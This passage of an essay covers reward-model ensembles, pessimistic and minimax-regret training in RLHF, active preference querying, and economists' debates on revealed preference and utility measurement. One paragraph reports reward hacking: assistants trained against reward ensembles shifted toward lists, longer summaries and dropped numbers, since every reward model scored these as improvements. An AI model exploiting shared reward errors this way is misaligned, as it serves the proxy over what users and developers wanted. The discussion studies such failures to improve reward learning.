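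The more basic problem is that the ensemble's members may agree because of the method used to fit them, not because the data rule out other rewards. Suppose a researcher fits rewards to the cart worker's demonstrations five times, each time with a method that favours values near zero. All five fits might give dock B a reward near zero, although any number below dock A's reward fits the worker's behaviour. An ensemble contains only a few rewards found by one training procedure, and these can lie close together in a very large identified set.

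To test how much reward models vary with the random seeds used in training, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 models for each task and model size, combining five seeds for pretraining with five for the later training on the task. The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

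This variety improved results in a summarisation task, where the researchers generated several summaries and kept the one with the highest reward. When a single reward model made the selection, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one 85.3 percent of the time. This rose to 87.3 percent for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining seed and 90 percent for ensembles whose members had different seeds.

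Using an ensemble did not remove errors that all its members shared. When the researchers trained an assistant against an ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, while roughly 8 percent of those in the comparison data were. In one task, summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every member scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

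*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for the models' average reward, which includes any error they share. If every model's score is too high by 2 and also has an independent error of about 1, averaging 100 models reduces the independent error to about 0.1 but leaves the shared error at 2.

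Manski gives a related warning about climate models. The squared error of an average forecast can never exceed the average squared error of the individual forecasts. This follows from algebra and holds even when every forecast is too low. If two models predict 2 and 4 degrees of warming and the truth is 5, the average forecast of 3 has a squared error of 4, while the models' squared errors average 5.

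### Training against unfavourable rewards

A developer can search for the relevant rewards instead of hoping that an ensemble contains them. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, look for a reward model that still predicts the comparisons well but gives the lowest possible score to the answers that would be selected using it. They measure this score relative to a reference policy, because otherwise lowering every score by the same amount would look like caution without changing which answers are selected.

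The method was also tested on summaries, again by generating several and keeping the one with the highest reward. The selected summary beat a human-written one 32.0 percent of the time with an ordinary reward model and 39.2 percent with the pessimistic reward model. Policies trained on the pessimistic reward also did well without the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. The theoretical guarantee covers only policies whose answers are well represented in the data.

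Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare caution about returns with caution about regret. They assume that the true rewards for the answers to a prompt differ from the learned ones by at most a fixed total. Suppose three answers have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the total error is at most 2. The policies below give the probability of each answer:

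| Rule | Policy | Average learned reward | Worst-case return | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the learned reward | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximin | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minimax regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Maximin splits the probability evenly between the top two answers, which limits the damage from an error in either one. Minimax regret puts more probability on the answer that looks best. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards put the answers in the right order, minimax regret does at least as well as maximin under the true rewards.

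They then trained a small language model with half a billion parameters against a learned reward and judged it with a separate, larger reward model. The table shows each method's highest improvement over the starting model during training, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret, full version | 1.43 |
| GRPO (ordinary training) | 1.27 |
| PPO (ordinary training) | 1.20 |
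| Minimax regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Maximin | 0.79 |

The full version allows for larger errors as the policy moves away from the starting model, and it spreads its correction over several sampled answers instead of one. The simpler version did slightly worse than ordinary training, so these details mattered as much as the switch from returns to regret.

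The judge in this experiment was itself a reward model, and the researchers also used it to set the initial allowance for error and tune the method. A developer without a better judge would have to guess how wrong the learned reward might be. Maximin used the same information about errors, though, so comparing the two rules seems fair.

Maximin's poor result here is compatible with the success of Xu and colleagues, because pessimism does less harm when the data limit how unfavourable the rewards can be. Their unfavourable rewards still had to predict the comparisons, while the maximin opponent here could change any answer's reward within the allowance, whatever the comparisons implied.

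### Objections to cautious rules

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, both ensembles and maximin did worse than training that ignored uncertainty. A cautious rule gives up some return whenever the best guess is right, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents large enough losses when the guess is wrong.

When the set of possible rewards is wide, a decision rule can also end up favouring almost no option over the others. If we raise the allowed error in the three-answer example from 2 to 100, minimax regret gives each answer a probability of about a third. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes the same progression for a planner with experimental data, who should follow the estimate while the ambiguity is small compared with sampling error, randomise more as the ambiguity grows, and eventually ignore the experiment. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021)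 likewise finds that the minimax-regret rule randomises only when the identified set is large relative to the noise.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) adds that minimax regret often has several solutions, which can lead to different actions given the same data. When they do, a planner who adopted the rule to avoid arbitrary choices would still have to choose arbitrarily among the solutions.

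Bayesians can object that a cautious rule still brings in a prior. In the example with the second reward multiplied by ten, a developer who can randomise should, under minimax regret, use B 78 percent of the time and C 22 percent, which lowers the maximum regret from 10 to 8.7. A developer who gave the first reward a probability of 87 percent would find B and C equally good, and better than A, so the same mixture would be one of their best choices. Minimax regret therefore works as if it used that prior, although the 87 percent comes from the scale of the rewards and not from evidence about which reward is correct.

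This objection is strong when we know something about which rewards are plausible, but otherwise averaging may add little. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* calculates the average of all rewards that fit an optimal expert, under priors chosen to make this tractable. After rescaling, the average reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action, except in states the expert never visits, where all actions score the same. For the cart, this means 1 for going to dock A and 0 for going to B or waiting. If dock A closes, the average reward gives no reason to prefer either remaining option.

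Manski concedes that the list of possible states is also subjective, but it can be based partly on data and on widely accepted assumptions. That seems a good reason to prefer minimax regret when people disagree about the prior but agree on how to measure a loss.

### Asking another question

The alternative is to narrow the set of rewards that fit the data. In the cart example, waiting earns 0 and dock B may earn either 5 or −5. Learning B's reward has no value while dock A is open. If A closes, sending the cart to B could earn 5 less than waiting, or waiting could earn 5 less than sending it. Tossing a coin before each trip limits this expected loss to 2.5 per trip. Asking whether a run to B is better than waiting removes the loss. Over 1,000 trips, the answer saves an expected 2,500 compared with tossing a coin, whichever reward is correct, so the question would be worth asking even if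 it meant giving up a lot of reward.

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) values data by how much they lower the minimax regret. For the two treatments, the planner starts with a maximum loss of about 17 points. A study that narrowed the range for the second treatment's survival rate from 30–90 percent to 50–70 percent would reduce this loss to about 7 points, while one that narrowed it to 35–85 percent would reduce the loss only to about 15. The planner can't know in advance which result a study will give, but can compare the range of possible gains with the study's cost.

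Regan and Boutilier use regret to choose the questions. Each question asks whether the reward for some action in some state is at least a given number, and the answer halves the remaining range. They note that a choice involving a gamble could replace the direct question and may be easier for people to answer. A simple strategy is to always ask about the widest range, but theirs gives more weight to actions that either the current policy or its strongest rival would take often.

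They tested both strategies on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. Their own strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the ranges still had 67.8 percent of their original total length. The simple strategy cut this length to 15.6 percent but lowered regret more slowly. Most of the extra information it gathered about the reward didn't matter for the decision.

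In a larger problem, about sharing computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 percent of the 900 combinations of state and action. Questions chosen by maximin covered 68 percent and led to worse policies. The simulated user in these tests always answered correctly, so real people would probably need more questions.

Asking is most valuable when the rewards that fit the data lead to different policies, the developer will use the policy many times, and someone can answer reliably. A robust rule is more useful when a decision can't wait, or when no feasible question would distinguish the candidate rewards. If the usual questions can't distinguish them, the developer may need a new kind of menu, such as comparisons across prompts, or observations of behaviour in a second environment.

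Choosing questions on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees would have missed the problem with the assistant's lists, because every reward model gave them higher scores. A developer could find such errors by asking raters to compare the trained model's new answers with ordinary ones. This requires new ratings after each round of training, since the trained model may by then produce answers that the earlier comparisons did not cover.

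## Whether economists see a gap in the data or nothing more to find

A developer who asks raters another question assumes that there is an answer to find. Economists have argued for almost a century about whether this is true of utility. Some think that a complete record of what a person would choose contains everything there is to know about their utility. Others think that choices are evidence of something in the mind. Many econometricians work without taking a side. Moscati (2023), in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, treats whether utility corresponds to anything mental as one of several questions that have accompanied the theory, many of them still without a consensus.

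### Utility as a summary of choice

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Lionel Robbins argued that economists cannot compare one person's satisfaction with another's because there is "no means of testing the magnitude of A's satisfaction as compared with B's". If Ana says she enjoys a meal more than Ben does, and Ben disagrees, nothing either of them buys will settle the disagreement. Economists could still recommend taxing the rich to help the poor, but Robbins regarded the assumption that money matters more to the poor as a value judgement, not a finding. He did not deny that Ana and Ben have feelings, and his claim that economists cannot compare those feelings is weaker than the claim that there is nothing to compare.

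In 1938, Samuelson tried to explain demand without utility. His theory did not reproduce everything that utility theory implies about demand, and he wrote that he could not see why the missing part mattered. Houthakker supplied that part in 1950, which gave the two theories the same implications. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson then said he had always wanted to put the full theory on firmer, observable foundations.

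"The Case for Mindless Economics" (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2008) takes a more radical position. In "Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics", Dietrich and List (2016) find three claims in it: that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, that two theories which imply the same choices are the same theory, and that a theory should ideally describe choices as maximising something. If the second claim is right, the utilities (0, 6, 10) and (2, 20, 32) express the same hypothesis about a person, and asking which is correct is like asking whether a table is 2 metres or 200 centimetres long.

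In *Rational Decisions* (2009), Ken Binmore treats utility as a description of choices rather than their cause. On his view, if a woman chooses coffee, we assign it a higher utility because she chose it. This answers Samuelson's worry about circular explanations, but only because we no longer use utility to explain why she chose coffee.

The strongest argument for this view is that it explains why economists can do so much without settling what utility is. Econlib (2006) accepted part of Gul and Pesendorfer's case, agreeing that a study of brains cannot refute a theory that is only about choices, just as a study of cats cannot refute a theorem about prime numbers. But it criticized them for nearly separating economics from psychology by definition. Schipper objects instead that standard economics itself has content that no general choice procedure could reveal. If so, economists who followed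 Gul and Pesendorfer strictly would have to give up part of the theory they were defending.

### Preferences as states of mind

Dietrich and List call Gul and Pesendorfer's view behaviourism and their own mentalism. They object that behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists see trails in a cloud chamber and infer that electrons exist.

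Their positive argument is that if economics is a normal science, economists should accept that preferences and beliefs are real. Nearly every economic theory of individual choice contains something that plays the role of a preference or a belief, and scientists normally accept, at least provisionally, that the things their best theories require are real.

An economist who values a theory only for its predictions can reject this appeal to normal scientific practice. Dietrich and List also make an exception for theories that we have independent reasons to doubt, and this could be a large exception. Most people in the portfolio experiment, for example, violated GARP. But those violations are evidence against one theory of preferences, and a better theory might still include preferences of some kind.

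An example from Amartya Sen (1993) shows what behaviourists might miss. A dinner guest who can choose a large, a medium or a small apple takes the medium one. When only the medium and the small apple are left, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. He may be following a rule of politeness, or he may have complicated preferences about apples in particular company. Both explanations can fit everything he does at the table, but they describe different reasoning, and we would expect his answer to depend on which is true if we asked him why he chose as he did.

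Daniel Hausman, another mentalist, defines a preference as a comparative evaluation that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. This makes preference a mental ranking, without amounts. A mentalist can therefore believe there is a fact about whether someone prefers coffee to tea without believing there is one about how much. Dietrich and List note that most economists would call it indeterminate which von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function is a person's real one, and that this matters little unless we want to measure well-being.

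Economists who want to measure well-being often look beyond choices. John Harsanyi wrote in 1955 that we have two indicators of other people's utility, their choices and their expressions of satisfaction. Kimball and Willis argue that we can learn something about a person's preferences from the short-run change in their happiness after they hear news. But they treat long-run happiness as one good among others, like health or entertainment, so even a perfect record of it would not measure utility.

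Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky reached a similar conclusion from a laboratory experiment on redistribution and surveys about important economic decisions. They found that choices alone mismeasure welfare because people's preferences depend on which options are available, as with the person who shares only to avoid guilt. They also found that reported happiness and satisfaction were not enough, so they combined these reports with choices. These results support collecting more than choices, but they also show that there is not yet an agreed way to measure utility from people's mental states.

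### Identification relative to a question

Gao takes no position on which assumptions a researcher should make or which quantities to study. A researcher applies his test after choosing both, and can do so without deciding what utility is.

Suppose people either buy a coffee or go without, and their choices follow the logit model. Each unit of money is worth 0.5 units of utility. At the current price, both options have a utility of 0, so half the people buy. A price cut of 2 raises the utility of buying to 1. By the formula we used for the bus manager, the average value of having this choice rises from 0.69 to 1.31, a gain of 0.62 units of utility, or 1.24 units of money.

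If we add 10 to the utility of both options, the gain is still 1.24 in money. If we double every utility and every error, the utility gain and the utility of money both double, so the gain in money is still 1.24. Gao concludes that in this model, changes in welfare measured in money don't depend on the normalization, unlike levels and percentages.

According to a 2024 result by Debopam Bhattacharya, Pascaline Dupas and Shin Kanaya, which Gao cites, fixing the utility of the outside option (going without, in the example) is harmless for welfare analysis in standard discrete choice models, but not when people's choices affect one another. If a policy persuades most of a village to join a scheme, for example, staying out may become better or worse than before, so the researcher can no longer assume that its utility stays at zero.

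Economists can agree on the figure of 1.24 even if they disagree about what it reveals about the customer's mind. That disagreement returns over whether a gain of 1.24 matters as much for a rich customer as for a poor one. Adding up the money treats the two gains as equally important, and no amount of purchase data supports that treatment over any other.

### Do gambles measure strength of preference?

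When von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive a utility scale from choices between gambles, many economists asked whether it was the same as the old scale of felt satisfaction. On a scale where A is 0 and C is 10, B has a utility of 6 for a person who is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of C and a 40 percent chance of A. B may give this person six-tenths as much satisfaction as C. Or it may give only half as much, and the person dislikes risk enough to demand a 60 percent chance of C instead of 50. Both explanations predict the same choices between gambles.

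Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage argued in 1948 that because people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, the utility of money must rise more and more slowly at some levels of wealth and faster and faster at others. If utility measured satisfaction, this would be a surprising discovery about how much people enjoy money. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (Cunningham, 2017), Samuelson found the argument ridiculous and replied that there was "as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal". People may buy lottery tickets simply because they enjoy gambling.

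*How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016) describes how Samuelson, a severe critic of the theory in the spring of 1950, came to support it by 1952 after corresponding with Savage, Friedman and Jacob Marschak. He came to accept the independence axiom, which restricts how people choose between gambles but doesn't require the utilities to measure how anything feels.

Supporters of expected utility mostly agreed that it didn't measure feelings. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that their scale had any normative significance, and that Savage warned readers not to confuse it with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations". In 1951 William Baumol criticised the theory from what he called an ordinalist view, and Friedman and Savage replied that it was a hypothesis about behaviour, to be judged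 by its predictions. Baumol summed up the emerging consensus in the title of a 1958 article, "The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal". The utility numbers are unique once a zero and a unit are chosen, but they only rank gambles.

Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that economists were using the word "utility" for two different measurements. Older economists meant the result of comparing increments of satisfaction, while von Neumann and Morgenstern meant the result of comparing gambles. There was no reason to expect the two to give the same numbers. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the older measurement has any result. The Mises Institute's *Utility Theory*, a 1956 essay by Murray Rothbard, denied that it does, arguing that psychological magnitudes have no unit and that choices show only which option a person prefers.

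The philosopher Patrick Suppes disagreed. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe his position as a choice-based cardinalism, in which utility represents differences in preference and is still connected empirically to choices. Suppose someone who owns one A and one B is offered a free upgrade, either from A to B or from B to C. Taking the first upgrade suggests that B is more than halfway from A to C in utility. But the person is also choosing between bundles, either two Bs or an A and a C. The choice therefore compares the differences in utility between the items only if the value of one item doesn't depend on the other, as we assumed for the vouchers.

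### Harsanyi, Sen and Weymark

The dispute had practical consequences because Harsanyi used the scale from gambles to defend utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of people's well-being. His 1955 Aggregation Theorem assumes that each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the planner's does too. It also assumes that if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the planner does too, and strictly prefers it if someone does. Harsanyi proved that the planner then ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Roughly, the last condition makes the planner's utility depend only on the individuals' utilities, and only a weighted sum is compatible with taking expected values.

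The theorem leaves open what the weights should be, so it does not solve Robbins's problem of comparing different people's utilities. Sen's more basic objection was that the utilities being added might not measure even one person's well-being. John Weymark later formalised this objection.

Suppose Ana and Ben both have utilities u of 0, 6 and 10 for A, B and C, and the planner weights them equally. The planner can give B to both, or C to one and A to the other. Suppose also that each person's actual well-being is w = u²/10.

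| | Both get B | One gets C, the other A |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of u | 12 | 10 |
| Sum of w | 7.2 | 10 |

Harsanyi's planner gives both of them B. If w measures well-being, a utilitarian would not do this, because it produces less total well-being. The planner is favouring the person who would otherwise be worse off.

Harsanyi saw no point in redescribing the decision this way. He called it a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", by which a person could follow the utilitarian formula while refusing to be called a utilitarian. Sen imagined a conversation in which one person asks another what his welfare numbers mean if they don't come from gambles. The other answers, "They reflect my views of the welfare levels and gaps", and adds that the numbers are a matter of introspection.

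In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves suggests that Harsanyi may have thought a term had no meaning without a procedure for measuring it, while Sen thought intuition was enough. Greaves rejects both positions. Physicists can't define mass through measurement without using force or other theoretical terms, yet "mass" is meaningful. And someone may feel strongly that the prime minister's house must either be or not be "blorg", a word nobody has ever used, but that intuition doesn't make whether it is "blorg" a real question.

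Greaves suggests instead that "well-being" was partly indeterminate before the 1940s. A cubic package that is "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide if we mean twice the side length, but not if we mean twice the area or volume, and ordinary talk about size doesn't tell us which we mean. Earlier utilitarians may have used "well-being" similarly, with a clear order but no settled scale. On this view, Harsanyi made the word more precise and then proved something about it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already compared utility to temperature, which people could only put in order until thermometry gave it a scale.

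Greaves considers other possible scales. If well-being is happiness, we might count the smallest distinguishable steps between two states, or use some physical quantity such as the firing rate of certain neurons. We could also add up the contributions of health, housing and other parts of life, if each contributed independently. The first two scales depend on facts about the brain that nobody has established, and the third requires an independence that is implausible. Still, someone who thinks one of these scales is correct can reasonably say that Harsanyi was writing about a different quantity.

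There is an argument for using the scale from gambles, whatever we call it. Suppose a planner who maximises the sum of w can either give Ana and Ben B each, for a total of 7.2, or toss a coin to decide which of them gets C and which gets A, for a total of 10. The planner chooses the coin toss. But Ana and Ben would each rather have B, which is worth 6 to them on the scale from gambles, than an even chance of A or C, which is worth 5, so the planner overrules them both about a risk that only they bear.

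Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi along related lines. They start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and assume it extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies the theorem's conditions. The ranking by the sum of w in our example can't be extended this way, because no positive weights on Ana's and Ben's u would make giving C to just one of them, whichever one it is, better than giving them both B. A utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions therefore has a reason to use u. One who thinks w is the right measure has to reject one of those conditions, most plausibly the one about respecting unanimous preferences.

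Other defenses of Harsanyi rely on measurement theory. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but finds that it gives no compelling ethical reason to treat the utility scale as a measure of well-being. The argument from unanimity gives a reason to respect people's attitudes to risk, but it doesn't show that gambles reveal how strongly people feel.

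### The recent defence of revealed preference

Most philosophers of economics have sided with the mentalists, but Johanna Thoma, Christopher Clarke and Kate Vredenburgh have recently defended parts of the behaviourist position. Beck replies by first separating three things that people call revealed preference theory: a set of methods for deriving utility functions from choices, the thesis that choices are the only evidence, and the thesis that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. Beck accepts the methods and attacks the two theses, mainly the one about what preferences are.

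Thoma argues that treating preferences as patterns of choice keeps economics separate from psychology, protects it from doubtful psychological theories, and lets one theory cover agents who make decisions in very different ways. Beck replies that functionalism has the same practical advantages. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, so a preference can be whatever plays a certain role in producing choices, and economists needn't know how it works.

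Thoma also argues that the preferences in economic models are too detailed to be states of mind. A woman drinks coffee because she likes the taste, but has tea before an important meeting to stay calm. To describe her choices consistently, an economist must rank "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting". She probably never forms such a preference in her mind. Beck answers that the preference could be the whole mechanism that produces her choices, including parts she isn't aware of.

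Thoma anticipates this answer and objects that it explains nothing extra, but Beck disagrees. If we only observe her on quiet days, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea summarises her choices perfectly. But it is false as a claim about the mechanism behind those choices, because it rules out her switch to tea before a meeting. This is a good argument against equating preferences with the choices a person has made. It is weaker against behaviourists who also count what she would choose before a meeting, since they too can say the function is wrong.

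Another dispute is about the role of beliefs. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado, we shouldn't conclude that Sam prefers wasabi. Thoma lets economists use people's beliefs to describe their options, so that Sam chose "what looks like avocado". A feature belongs in the description if believing it was absent would change the person's choice. Beck objects that these are exactly the features the person cares about, so Thoma is relying on motives without calling them that. But we could find these features by changing what people believe and watching what they choose. If both accounts need the same information, a behaviourist can equally say that there is no need to call these features motives.

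Beck is more convincing about causes. If preferring coffee just is choosing it, the preference can't cause the choice. Vredenburgh suggests an account of causation on which one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second. The independence axiom links choosing coffee over tea to choosing a lottery ticket for coffee over a ticket for tea, so perhaps one choice could cause the other. Beck imagines changing only the first choice, for instance by pushing the person's hand towards the tea. Whatever made her want coffee is still there, so she will still pick the coffee ticket. The two choices therefore have a common cause.

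Vredenburgh also proposes treating a preference as a set of facts about what a person chooses in each context, with the context as the cause of the choice. Clarke's account of preferences as links between inputs and outputs is similar. Beck tests this idea with an example from Francesco Guala. Tony and Vince both refuse to give money for a Christmas fair. Tony refuses because he expects nobody else to give, and he regrets that there will be no fair, while Vince hates fairs. We can infer from Tony's regret that he would give if his neighbours did. A behaviourist can record that he gives once they do, but cannot readily explain why his regret was evidence for this beforehand.

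This is a strong reason to use evidence other than choices, but it doesn't show that the states behind our choices have a unit or a zero. Even if Beck is right about everything, the person who is indifferent between B and a 60 percent chance of C might still have no fact in their mind about whether B is halfway between A and C.

### Which limits are gaps in the data

Behaviourists and mentalists agree that data are missing when a further choice could answer the question. The shopper whose purchases didn't show whether she preferred (6, 1) to (3, 3) would presumably pick one if we offered her both. Even Gul and Pesendorfer could call this missing data, because their theories cover choices that people could make as well as those they have made.

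The bus manager's rewards are a less obvious example. His replacement decisions fit two sets of rewards that differed by potential shaping, but the difference would matter if the company let him choose between a bus with a new engine and one with a worn engine. The new engine is worth 3.9 more to him under the original rewards and 13.9 more under the altered ones. If we use the logarithms of his choice probabilities as rewards, he should be indifferent. This choice would reveal which rewards were wrong, so the data on his replacement decisions had a gap.

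Hidden mixtures are usually gaps in the data too. The grocer didn't know whether apple buyers preferred cherries or dragonfruit, but a loyalty card would have shown which. The missing data are harder to identify when one person's ranking changes from moment to moment. We would have to ask about both apples and cherries while the same ranking lasted. If the ranking changed with every question, no record of separate choices could link the two answers, and a behaviourist would have little reason to think they were linked.

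Nearly everyone treats the zero and unit of one person's utility as conventions, though someone who equates utility with happiness might put zero where life feels neither good nor bad. Economists disagree, as they did in the 1950s, about whether the spacing between options is also a convention, and they disagree even more about comparisons between people. A behaviourist thinks that comparing Ana's utility with Ben's is a value judgement, while a mentalist may think that Ana really could gain more than Ben, and that we have only weak evidence about whether she does.

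Economists disagree most clearly about beliefs and mistakes. We can test for some mistakes, for example by telling Sam that the green paste is wasabi and seeing whether he still chooses it. But no choice can show whether the worker who always takes carts to dock A seeks the highest reward or the lowest. Gul and Pesendorfer's second claim implies that these two explanations are one theory written in two ways. A mentalist would reply that they differ because the worker gets what he wants in only one of them.

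The difference matters for a robot meant to help the worker. A behaviourist could program it to give people what they choose, but that is a rule about how to treat people, and the equivalence of the two theories doesn't justify it. Bernheim and Rangel adopt such a rule explicitly when they define welfare by choice. The mentalist must provide some evidence about what the worker wants that doesn't assume he usually does what he wants.

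### Is there a true reward behind the labels?

Researchers often test reward learning on simulated people, as Kallus did. A true reward exists in these experiments because the researcher wrote it. They can show that a method would recover a person's reward function if the person had one, but not that people have one.

Suppose a developer collects payments like those in Whitfill and Slocum's study. Ana would pay 20 to replace a response with a new one, and Ben would pay 5 to keep the original. Ana's payments have a standard deviation of 10, and Ben's have a standard deviation of 2. If the developer adds up the payments, the total favours the new response by 15. If the developer first divides each payment by that person's standard deviation, Ana's becomes 2 and Ben's becomes 2.5, which favours the original.

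A follower of Robbins would say that no true total exists, so the developer is deciding how much each rater counts and should defend that decision on ethical grounds. A mentalist who believes that strengths of preference can be compared between people would treat dividing by the standard deviation as an estimate that could be wrong. Ben's payments may vary little because he has less money, or because he cares less about most responses, and the developer could look for evidence of either. An econometrician would point out that the choice of response changes with the scaling, so the developer cannot present it as a finding from the payments.

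The same applies to the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. If raters can't make sense of comparing a cooking answer with a medical one, behaviourists would see nothing left to estimate, and the developer has to decide where to set a filter's threshold for each subject.

All these answers treat preferences as basic. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to this, whether preferences are taken as a description of what people value, as evidence about it, or as the standard an AI system should meet. It argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they need to choose, and that some of those values may be incommensurable, meaning the person has no common scale for weighing them.

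Suppose a rater compares a frank and a gentle reply to a grieving user and picks each half the time. A Bradley-Terry model gives the two replies equal rewards. We can test this by improving the frank reply slightly, so that it beats its earlier version in 62 percent of comparisons. If the rewards were equal, the improved reply should also beat the gentle one 62 percent of the time. A rater who can't weigh frankness against kindness may still choose evenly between the improved reply and the gentle one. We could learn more about this rater's values, but no single reward function would describe them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that allow for such cases, for example by giving an option a range of utilities or a separate number for each value.

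They conclude that reward learning is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. They would align a general assistant with standards for what a good assistant does, negotiated by the people it affects. Raters would then have a clearer question to answer than which reply they prefer. But if a developer still collected the answers as comparisons, they could not determine the same scales and constants as before. The people negotiating the standards would also have to agree on how to weigh frankness against kindness when the two conflicted.
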